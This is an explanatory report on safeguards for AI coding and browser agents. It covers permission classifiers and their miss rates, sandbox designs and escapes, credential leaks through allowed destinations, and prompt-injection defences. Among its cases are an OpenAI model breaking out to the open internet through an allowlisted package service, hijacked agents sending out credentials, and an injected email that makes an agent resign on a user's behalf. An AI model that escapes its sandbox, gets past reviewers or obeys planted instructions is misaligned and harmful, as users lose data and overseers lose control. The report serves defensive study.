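In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

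The first outside test of auto mode, a stress test in April described in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), was much less favorable. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that external testing found a miss rate of up to 81%, with 36.8% of actions never reaching the classifier. Stress tests use hard cases, so the 81% doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work. The 36.8% is harder to dismiss because it results from the design, and improving the model won't let the classifier stop actions it never receives. Anthropic has revised auto mode a good deal since April, so repeating the test would be useful.

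### Is the average user any better?

A miss rate of 17% sounds bad until one asks what users miss. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never actually ran.)

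The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so if Anthropic had kept them as a second check behind the classifier, 110 would still have got through.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but the early figure seems more important to me. Fresh testers were already approving about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main reason they approved them.

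One explanation is that the code wasn't the testers' own and no real passwords or customers were at risk. A developer who sees a command to delete the company's production database has much more reason to stop. The testers were also paid to get through coding tasks, and many may have assumed that the environment was safe. The study therefore probably understates how well people protect their own systems, although I can't say by how much.

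The test may also have been fairly easy for the classifier, because a classifier that looks for missing consent should catch a dangerous command unrelated to the user's request. Its errors in March came from commands that were related to the request but went beyond it. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this study.

Still, these objections are unlikely to reverse the result for inattentive users, because the gap is so large. The break-even point is more useful than the headline comparison. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, a human reviewer has to catch more than 83% to do better. Some careful developers surely do, especially in a short session on a system they know well, but the study doesn't report how many.

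Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

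These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode had the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, the flagged cases of serious harm would be 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions. The people who had chosen auto mode by June may also have been doing different work from those who hadn't. On the other hand, the comparison may be unfair to auto mode, because its sessions probably run longer and have more chances to go wrong. I consider this result mild support.

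Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the third test. Over two weeks it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

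The unseen attacks are better evidence because Anthropic could have tuned the classifier to the shared ones. If the miss rate on the unseen set also started at 12%, halving it and adding the new errors would leave about 8%, a reduction of about a third rather than a half. The test compares two versions of the classifier, so it doesn't show how either compares with people.

Anthropic designed or commissioned all three studies and a separate prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs, in which no attack succeeded against auto mode. It published all the results in the post announcing the new default. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and Apollo's use of unseen attacks was a sensible precaution. But Ji and colleagues' stress test shows that a miss rate depends heavily on who picks the cases.

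### Codex's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026, about a month after Anthropic's preview. OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Unlike Anthropic's preview, it starts with a default sandbox, and whatever the sandbox permits needs no approval. When an action would go beyond the sandbox, such as reaching a blocked website, Auto-review decides in the user's place whether to allow it.

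| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Most shell commands, web requests, outside services and edits elsewhere on the computer | Requests to leave the sandbox, plus connected tools and new websites that need approval |
| What skips review | Reading, most edits in the project, actions under narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox and policy already allow |
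| What the reviewer receives | User messages, tool calls, CLAUDE.md | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool output |
| Limit on denials | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have had to respond to all 720 requests.

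In OpenAI's safety tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that involved remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed with Auto-review that the cases it missed weren't serious. Auto-review scored 96.1% on a third test with a more generous standard, which counted a success if it would have rejected any action in a dangerous session, even if that action wasn't the one that did the damage.

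These scores can't be compared with Anthropic's 17% to decide which reviewer is better, because OpenAI invented its cases of overreach while Anthropic took its cases from real sessions, and the two reviewers judge different kinds of action. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review accepted 99.1% of requests that users had approved. This measure of convenience treats the users' approvals as correct, so if tired users had approved something dangerous, the reviewer would have scored better by approving it too.

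When a reviewer misses a harmful command, the damage can also differ between the two products. Either reviewer can let such a command run with wide access, but a Codex command that never asks to leave the sandbox stays inside it, regardless of any model's decision. Claude Code also has a sandbox that works with auto mode, but auto mode can run without it. In that case, the classifier is often the only safeguard preventing a shell command from reaching the rest of the computer.

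Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, also doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, so an agent could wreck the project folder without triggering a review. OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewer offers no deterministic guarantee, that testers have misled it into approving commands, and that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. It advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox to suit their work, and to avoid broad rules that let commands skip the reviewer.

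### Who gains from the change, and who loses

The case for automated review is strongest for people who had already stopped relying on permission prompts. A user in bypass mode has almost no checks to lose. Someone with a broad allow rule gains a check, since auto mode sets the rule aside. For a user who approves everything by reflex, the prompt always required a click but did not make them review the action.

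Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers. They lose a pause that the harness always enforces and the benefit of their own knowledge of the system, and rely instead on a model that will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But fewer users may be careful reviewers than believe they are, since many careful code reviewers in Wu and colleagues' survey admitted to approving actions without a close look.

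The new default doesn't automatically reach the people who stand to gain most, those who already use bypass mode. Claude Code keeps their setting and, at most, asks once whether they want to switch. It switches users without asking only if they had left the product in Manual. Many of them were surely approving actions without reading them, but this group also includes the careful reviewers. The change in the share of sessions in bypass mode since August would be one of the best measures of whether the new default worked, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

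The miss rates also don't show how many users a single weakness can affect. When one user approves a bad command, the mistake affects that user's systems. A classifier's weakness is the same for everyone who relies on it, so an attacker who finds a request that it reliably misjudges can use it repeatedly. The maker can also fix that weakness for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's attacks, but it can't fix users' inattention with an update.

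People who are interrupted less will probably let agents do more. In the study of paid testers, people missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. At those rates, agents would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous actions for more to get through the classifier than through manual approval. With a human reviewer who misses 30% and a classifier that misses 17%, less than twice as many would be enough. I think automated review is an improvement for most Claude Code users, given how they actually behave, but for careful users the benefit depends heavily on how much more they delegate and on what else limits the agent when the classifier is wrong.

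## How well do sandboxes contain agents, and how have they changed?

When a reviewer approves a command it should have blocked, a sandbox still limits what the command can reach. The sandboxes in current agent products do this fairly well, and most of their known failures involved openings the designers left on purpose, such as a shared folder or an approved web address. But many users don't have a sandbox switched on. OpenAI's Codex runs local commands in one by default, while Claude Code's sandbox has been optional since Anthropic added it in October 2025. Claude Cowork has changed the most, moving from a virtual machine on the user's computer to temporary sandboxes on Anthropic's servers.

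### Three designs and what they enclose

The most self-contained design runs code in a temporary container on the maker's servers, as Anthropic's Claude chat app does. Each session has its own files, which disappear when it ends, and the code never runs on the user's computer. The container relies on gVisor, a program that stands between the code and the server's kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network). If code escaped, it would mainly threaten Anthropic and its other customers. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's files.

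Coding agents in the cloud need more access because they install packages and save their work. OpenAI runs a Codex cloud job in two phases. The setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. Before the agent starts, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network. The cloud version of Claude Code, which Anthropic announced in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. A proxy (a program that relays network traffic) attaches the real credential only if the agent is pushing code to the permitted branch.

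An operating-system sandbox runs on the user's machine and restricts individual programs. On macOS, Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, which is built into the system. On Linux, they use bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the computer's files and network, and they can add seccomp, which filters a program's requests to the kernel. The restrictions also cover any programs that a command starts. This kind of sandbox starts quickly and lets the agent use the developer's installed tools, but the agent's commands share a kernel with everything else on the computer.

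Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. The agent's tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox setting that hides a folder from shell commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool. Local tool servers, programs that give the agent extra tools, run with the user's full access. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the user's real desktop. To put everything behind one boundary, users can run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox software.

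A full virtual machine has its own kernel, files and list of running programs, and a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) separates it from the host computer. Anthropic chose this design for Cowork so that the boundary would not depend on its users, who are mostly office workers. The first version gave the agent access to the folder the user selected and a settings folder, and kept passwords in the host computer's credential store.

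A virtual machine also hides the agent from a company's security software, which sees only one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The agent's logs can also explain activity that ordinary security software can't. OpenAI (2026) described how, when software on an employee's computer flags something odd, its security team uses an AI system to check Codex's logs for what the employee had asked for and which actions someone had approved.

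### Why file limits and egress control need each other

Suppose a planted instruction gets a coding agent to run a malicious script. If the sandbox restricts file access but leaves the network open, the script can't read the developer's private folders, but it can still send out the whole project, including any passwords saved in it, and download more malicious code.

If the sandbox limits the network but not files, the script can't send anything out at first. But it can change a file that the developer's terminal loads at startup, and the attacker's code will then run outside the sandbox with full network access. If the sandbox limits both, the script can still read and damage the project, but the harm stays there at least until the developer runs the project's code outside the sandbox.

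That last route is a concern because an agent's job is to write files that other programs will use. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to the product's own settings, the terminal's startup files and scripts that the version-control tool Git runs automatically, even inside folders where the agent may otherwise write. Codex makes a project's Git folder and its own settings folder read-only. These lists protect only the files that someone thought to include. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026 researchers got out of the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI without breaking the sandboxes themselves, and attributes the escapes to surrounding software that trusted the agent too much.

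By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can write to only a few folders but can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic promised in its launch post that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys" (files used to log in to other machines). Under the default settings, the agent can read those keys, so the promise depends entirely on egress control to stop it from sending them anywhere.

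The list of approved domains starts empty, so the protection is strong until the user adds to it. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out. By default, the filter checks only the domain name a program requests and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a malicious program may be able to disguise its real destination.

Users can deny sandboxed commands access to particular credential files, though Claude Code has no built-in list of them. A newer option gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real credential. The proxy swaps in the real credential when a request goes to an approved site, so a command can use it without exposing it to the agent. However, a mistake in the proxy could send the credential to the wrong place.

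### Which products have a sandbox on by default?

In its default permissions mode, Codex automatically applies a sandbox that limits writes and blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Codex recommends read-only access in folders without version control, presumably because mistakes there are harder to undo.

Network access was still off by default in July 2026, when OpenAI's *Permissions* documented a new system of access profiles, then in beta. A profile can also block access to secret files inside a project that the agent can otherwise edit.

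Windows was a large exception. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the engineer David Wiesen recounts that Codex had no Windows sandbox when he joined its team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. OpenAI has since built a sandbox of its own design because no existing Windows mechanism met its needs, according to InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026).

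Codex's Linux sandbox has also changed. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes it using seccomp and Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts file access. OpenAI later replaced Landlock with bubblewrap, but the default limits stayed much the same.

Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in October 2026, a year after its launch. Users can turn it on with a command, and administrators can require it. On Windows, it works only inside Microsoft's Linux environment. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

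An agent can also retry a failed sandboxed command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the user decides whether to allow the retry, and in auto mode the classifier decides. Bypass mode requires no approval, so the sandbox offers little protection against a hijacked agent, which can request the retry itself. An allow rule that covers the command also approves the retry without a prompt. Anthropic provides a strict mode that disables these retries.

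Many common tools, including Docker and most database clients, don't work inside the sandbox. This probably helps explain why Anthropic hasn't turned it on for everyone, since many people would switch off a default that broke their work. As a result, most new Claude Code sessions start with automated review and no sandbox boundary, the reverse of Codex's defaults.

Anthropic reported at launch that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That makes the agent much more convenient to use and may help people pay attention to the remaining prompts, but it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Anthropic also gave no figure for how many customers had turned the sandbox on.

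In its launch post, Anthropic claimed that the sandbox would keep even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". A year later, its documentation described the sandbox as a way to reduce risk and "not a complete isolation boundary". The later description is more accurate, because much of the product runs outside the sandbox.

### Two leaks through permitted paths

In January 2026, soon after Cowork launched, researchers showed that a malicious document could make it send a user's files to an attacker. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was preparing changes to the virtual machine.

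The virtual machine had worked as designed. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so the filter's list of approved destinations included their address. But those servers also store files for anyone with an account, including attackers, and the filter did not check whose account would receive the data.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the token issued to that Cowork session. The proxy had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish a hijacked Cowork session from any other customer uploading a file.

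Anthropic also stopped treating each allowlist entry as a safe destination, and now treats it as a grant of every capability the destination offers. GitHub, for example, lets users publish code as well as download it. Someone approving a domain therefore needs to ask what an agent could do there, and under whose account.

Agents can also use an allowed destination in ways its makers never intended. In July 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal test reached the open internet through flaws in a package service on its allowlist, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026).

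Lists of forbidden sites look weak. OpenAI's published network rules for its own staff block a well-known text-sharing site, but many other services accept uploads. The rule that Codex must get approval for any unfamiliar domain probably provides most of the protection.

The second leak came from Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The researchers were repeating one prompt that had already worked, so the result doesn't show how often phishing succeeds in general. Anthropic concluded that, because the instructions came from the user, only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, either by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or by stopping it from sending them.

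Claude Code's sandbox would provide only part of that protection under the October 2026 defaults. Sandboxed commands could still read the credentials. In Manual mode, an attempt to contact a new site would prompt the user for approval, but that user would be the employee who had just been tricked. In auto mode, a classifier would decide, giving weight to what the user has asked for. A strict allowlist would block the connection regardless of what the employee or the classifier decided, and a rule against reading the credentials file would prevent shell commands from getting the credentials to send.

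When the researchers shared the prompt on Anthropic's internal chat, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat and might follow the prompt. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Cowork's move from the laptop to the cloud

Cowork has had three main designs in less than a year. They differ in where they run the agent loop, the part of the harness that calls the model and carries out its tool calls.

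| | Agent loop | Commands and code | Local tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, January 2026 | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | In the same virtual machine | In the virtual machine where possible |
| Second version, in use by June 2026 | On the user's computer, outside the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | On the user's computer, outside the virtual machine |
| Cloud version, default from July 2026 | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | In the same sandbox | On the user's computer, through the desktop app |

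In the first version of Cowork, no part of the agent outside the virtual machine could grant an exception to the sandbox. Anthropic presented this as an advantage over Claude Code, where a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can let a command run outside the sandbox. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all.

Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine fixed that, because Claude could then respond and help find the fault. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed to reach databases on the user's computer.

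Anthropic judged that moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still contained any code that the agent ran. That reasoning is fair for code, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* shows that the agent's file edits and web requests also moved outside, where permission checks in the Cowork app controlled them. A mistake in those checks could now expose the user's computer directly. The tool servers gained the same access as any other program the user installs, although administrators can disable them.

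Claude Cowork began moving to the cloud in July 2026. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that sessions would run there by default, with local sessions still available. Individual subscribers lost that choice on 6 October. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that all their new tasks now run in the cloud, though they can finish old ones locally. Existing business installations can still run Cowork locally.

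Work now continues after users close the laptop, and the boundary around the agent is stronger. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys afterwards. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox that code inside can't reconfigure. The only credentials in the sandbox are tokens that expire within hours, and credentials for connected services never enter it.

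The cloud design also avoids the kind of escape demonstrated in SharedRoot, a report published by the security company Accomplish AI on 23 July 2026. Accomplish AI showed that an agent in a local Cowork session could use a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to reach files across the user's Mac. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. The Hacker News noted that cloud sessions avoided the problem but that people running Cowork locally were still exposed. "Informative" seems an odd label for a report showing that an agent could leave the folder meant to contain it, even if Anthropic was already moving most users to the cloud.

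In return, users gave up some privacy and control. Anthropic's servers now process any local file the agent opens, whereas before, the agent could open and edit files on the user's machine. Individual subscribers can't switch back. Anthropic directs people who want to keep new tasks on their computers to Claude Code. Its sandbox is off by default, so they may get less isolation than Cowork's old virtual machine gave them.

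While the desktop app is open, a cloud session can also act on the user's computer by working with files in connected folders, controlling a browser or operating the screen. Anthropic checks permissions for each local action, but those actions happen outside the cloud sandbox.

Companies' own security software can't observe a cloud session, but between June and October, Anthropic's compliance system for business customers began capturing Cowork activity.

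### Do standard components hold up better than custom ones?

Anthropic's general lesson from these products is that the standard components (hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp) held, while its own code around them failed. Skilled attackers had tried to break those standard components for years before AI agents existed.

The January leak went through Anthropic's own network filter, and the virtual machine was not breached. Claude Code's trust prompt failed because Anthropic's code read project settings too early. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* describes another mistake in Anthropic's code, in which Cowork started its virtual machine without checking whether someone had altered the disk image. That flaw was less serious than it sounds because the attacker already had to be running code on the user's Mac.

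Claude Code's sandbox has needed similar repairs. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had disabled them. The flaw was in Anthropic's code, which controls when the sandboxing tools Seatbelt and bubblewrap are used, not in the tools themselves.

SharedRoot is harder to fit into this pattern, since the component that failed, the Linux kernel, is about as standard as software gets. But its failure mattered so much because Anthropic had chosen to share the Mac's entire disk with Cowork's virtual machine and rely on the Linux kernel inside to hide everything except the connected folders. Anthropic had written that nothing else on the host was visible. That was true for the agent's ordinary account, but anyone who gained full control of the virtual machine could see the rest of the disk.

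Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argued that patching wouldn't solve the problem, because similar kernel flaws appear regularly and a product is always "structurally one bug behind". His company recommended sharing only the connected folders with the virtual machine, so that an attacker who took over the machine would gain little, whichever kernel flaw they had used. This seems the better fix and is consistent with Anthropic's own advice to design for the case where other defences fail.

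Sandboxes from established companies can also have security flaws. Docker, whose containers are an industry standard, sells Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS Host Files* reported flaws that could expose files or local services outside the agent's workspace. Docker fixed them in version 0.42.0.

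Version 0.43.0 introduced another flaw, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). Until Docker fixed it on 30 November, an update to a third-party add-on could make the product's proxy send a developer's key to a destination the developer hadn't approved, as Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* disclosed. PCQuest reported that the failure was in the newer code that handled credentials and that the virtual machine was not breached. This supports Anthropic's view if "standard" means long-tested, but not if it means made by a well-known company.

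The OpenAI test doesn't fit a simple split between standard and custom parts, because the model escaped through a package service that was an off-the-shelf product. Like the shared disk in SharedRoot and the network filter in the January leak, that service connected the agent's environment to something outside. Every useful sandbox needs some connections like these, and its designer has to decide how much to let through them.

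These cases are also a poor sample for comparing failure rates. Attackers and researchers tend to look for the easiest way out, so they will usually find a mistake in a new proxy before they try to break a hypervisor. The standard components may well be stronger, but some of their good record could come from attackers and researchers trying weaker components first.

Their long history may also be weaker evidence of security in future, because AI searches like the one that found the 1998 OpenBSD flaw will presumably find old flaws in the software that sandboxes depend on. Using well-tested parts is still sensible, but what an attacker could reach after breaking one matters more than it used to.

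## How have defences against prompt injection changed?

In 2025, makers of agent products defended against prompt injection mostly by warning users, asking them to confirm important actions, and training models to ignore planted instructions. They have since added filters on what an agent reads, checks on what it is about to do, and limits that still apply when the model follows an injected instruction. The two stages overlap, because makers kept the older defences and OpenAI's Atlas browser already let its agent work without the user's logins in 2025. The strictest limits remove the most features, and OpenAI leaves its strictest setting, Lockdown Mode, off by default.

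### Warnings and confirmations

In August 2025, Anthropic announced an invitation-only test of its browser agent, now called Claude in Chrome. Willison (2025) noted in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that most of the announcement was about security risks. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". One attack that succeeded in Anthropic's tests before it added new defences was an email claiming that emails had to be deleted for security reasons.

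Unlike a warning, which leaves users to decide which tasks are too risky, a confirmation lets them stop an agent that has already started. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the Atlas agent would ask before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI also advised against broad requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

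These confirmations are probably easier to judge than the shell commands that coding agents show, since most people can tell whether they meant to send a particular email. But the product has to detect that an action is consequential before it can ask the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's plan to make part of this detection deterministic. The agent must ask before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. It also asks before Chrome signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. For purchases and messages, Google promises only that the agent "will try to pause".

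### How OpenAI trains against its own attacks

Both Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to resist injections through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. In the version that Anthropic described in November 2025, the model meets planted instructions in simulated web content and earns a reward for recognizing and refusing them. The weakness of this approach is that a model may learn to resist only the kinds of attack it has met, so the maker needs a supply of new ones. In December 2025 OpenAI explained how it produced them for Atlas:

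1. OpenAI trains a language model as an attacker. Through reinforcement learning, it learns from its own successes and failures at getting a browser agent to do something harmful, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction. Some of these attacks unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps.
2. While working on an attack, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the target agent as if it had met the planted text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
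3. The attacker uses that record to revise the draft, and repeats this several times before settling on a final attack.
4. OpenAI trains an updated agent model against the best attacks, concentrating on those that currently work.
5. OpenAI releases the new checkpoint (a saved version of the trained model) to users. It also uses the attack records to improve the monitoring, standing instructions and other safeguards around the model.

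The attacker can learn much more from the record than from a pass or a fail. The record also includes reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. This should help the company find weaknesses before outsiders do, though they may still find some it missed.

OpenAI illustrated the loop with an attack its attacker had discovered. The attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instructions as authoritative, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. OpenAI doesn't say whether Atlas asked for confirmation before sending the letter.

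After finding a new class of attacks this way, OpenAI released a security update that gave all Atlas users a retrained model. OpenAI reported that its attacker had produced strategies that appeared in neither its human testing campaign nor outside reports. It did not give success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to say how much the update helped.

When OpenAI retired Atlas in August 2026, it warned users that a discontinued browser might stop receiving security updates. The browser agent remained in other products, and OpenAI kept developing the training method.

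OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that the company had built by July. GPT-Red trains alongside a varied group of defender models. It earns a reward when an attack works, while a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. If defenders didn't have to complete the task, they could do well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

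The December loop produced an update for one product's browser agent. OpenAI has since used GPT-Red's precursors to train each production model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6, so any product that runs on these models should benefit. OpenAI later used its newest automated attackers while preparing GPT-6 Astra, to look for jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

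Automated attackers also seem to have become much better. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Eight months later, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the live agent to slash the price of an expensive item and cancel another customer's order. Defenders can therefore learn a good deal from simulated attacks, but so could a criminal with a similar attacker, which is why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

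### Screening what the agent reads

Training changes how the model reacts to a planted instruction, while screening tries to spot the instruction before the model reacts to it. In Claude Code, a filter that Anthropic calls a probe scans the output of the agent's tools, including files, web pages, shell output and replies from outside services. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning before passing the content on. Anthropic describes the warning as an instruction to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. In the browser, the agent may also check with the user before it acts, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

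Adding a warning instead of deleting the content means that false alarms do little harm. An agent researching prompt injection, for example, can still read an article that quotes an attack. But the protection depends on the model acting on the warning, and the attacker is trying to fool that model. Chrome's filter is stricter. It checks each page while the main model is working, and Parker writes that it prevents actions based on content it has judged to be a deliberate attack.

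A more basic problem for filters is that some attacks look like ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the deception that fraudsters use on people. Its example is a 2025 email, written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, which said the assistant had full authorization. The attack worked half the time in testing. To catch it, a filter would have to recognize that the authorization was false, which OpenAI compares to detecting a lie without the necessary context.

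Anthropic's results are consistent with that argument. In November 2025, Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the success rate of its own automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. In a later Anthropic test with stronger attacks from professional testers, the best safeguards from November 2025 lowered the success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

### Checking the action instead of the text

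Anthropic therefore pairs the probe with auto mode's action classifier, which never sees tool output, so text planted there can't reach it directly. An attacker has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and make it produce an action that the classifier judges safe and in line with the user's request. Anthropic considers this significantly harder than beating either layer alone. A classifier of this kind would have had a good chance of catching the resignation letter, because the letter had nothing to do with the out-of-office reply the user wanted.

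Delegation complicates this because when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever it requests looks authorized. Anthropic runs the classifier at the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's words, and again when the second agent finishes, because that agent may have read a planted instruction. If the second check finds a problem, the first agent still receives the results, but with a security warning.

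Claude in Chrome now uses the same mechanism, so users no longer have to approve every action. In Anthropic's later test, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 when the probes and the classifier were both running, while 3.8% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded when neither was. The comparison doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

Google took a similar approach in Chrome. A planning model reads the page and proposes the next step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether that step serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects a step, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

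Parker says the design draws partly on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research project, and on the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans and uses tools. Chrome doesn't go that far, since its planner has to process a page to choose what to click. An attacker can therefore still influence what the planner proposes, and the critic has to catch harmful proposals. The critic should be good at spotting an action unrelated to the task, but less good at spotting a corrupted version of the task. For example, if a planted review leads an agent to choose the attacker's T-shirt over a better one, adding it to the cart still looks like what the user wanted.

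### Limiting which sites an agent can use

The same-origin policy normally stops one website from reading another's data in the browser. An agent can get around the policy without breaking it, because it can read the user's webmail in one tab and type into a stranger's site in another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a university study, demonstrated this kind of data theft in Atlas. It also found the preconditions for it in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, where the theft would first require a successful prompt injection.

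Google gives the agent two lists of sites for each task, one of sites it may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A separate gating function that isn't exposed to web content selects the sites for both lists.

Suppose a user asks the agent to collect the ingredients for a recipe and put them in a cart at an online grocer. The agent is allowed to read the recipe site, and to read and use the grocer's site. If a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open the user's webmail, the gating function should block it, because webmail is unrelated to the shopping. If the instruction is instead to add an expensive item to the cart, the site limit won't help, because the agent needs the grocer's site. The critic might reject the item, and the user should get a chance to review the order before paying.

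The limit also reduces what attackers can get into the model's input. When a page embeds content from an unrelated site, such as an advertisement, Chrome can withhold that content from the model.

Google did not ship the full design at first. According to Parker, the initial version tracked only the list of sites where the agent can both read and act, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks. Presumably, the agent could therefore also type into any site it was allowed to read, which would give attackers more places to send stolen data. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described the critic and a limit to relevant sites, but did not mention a separate read-only list.

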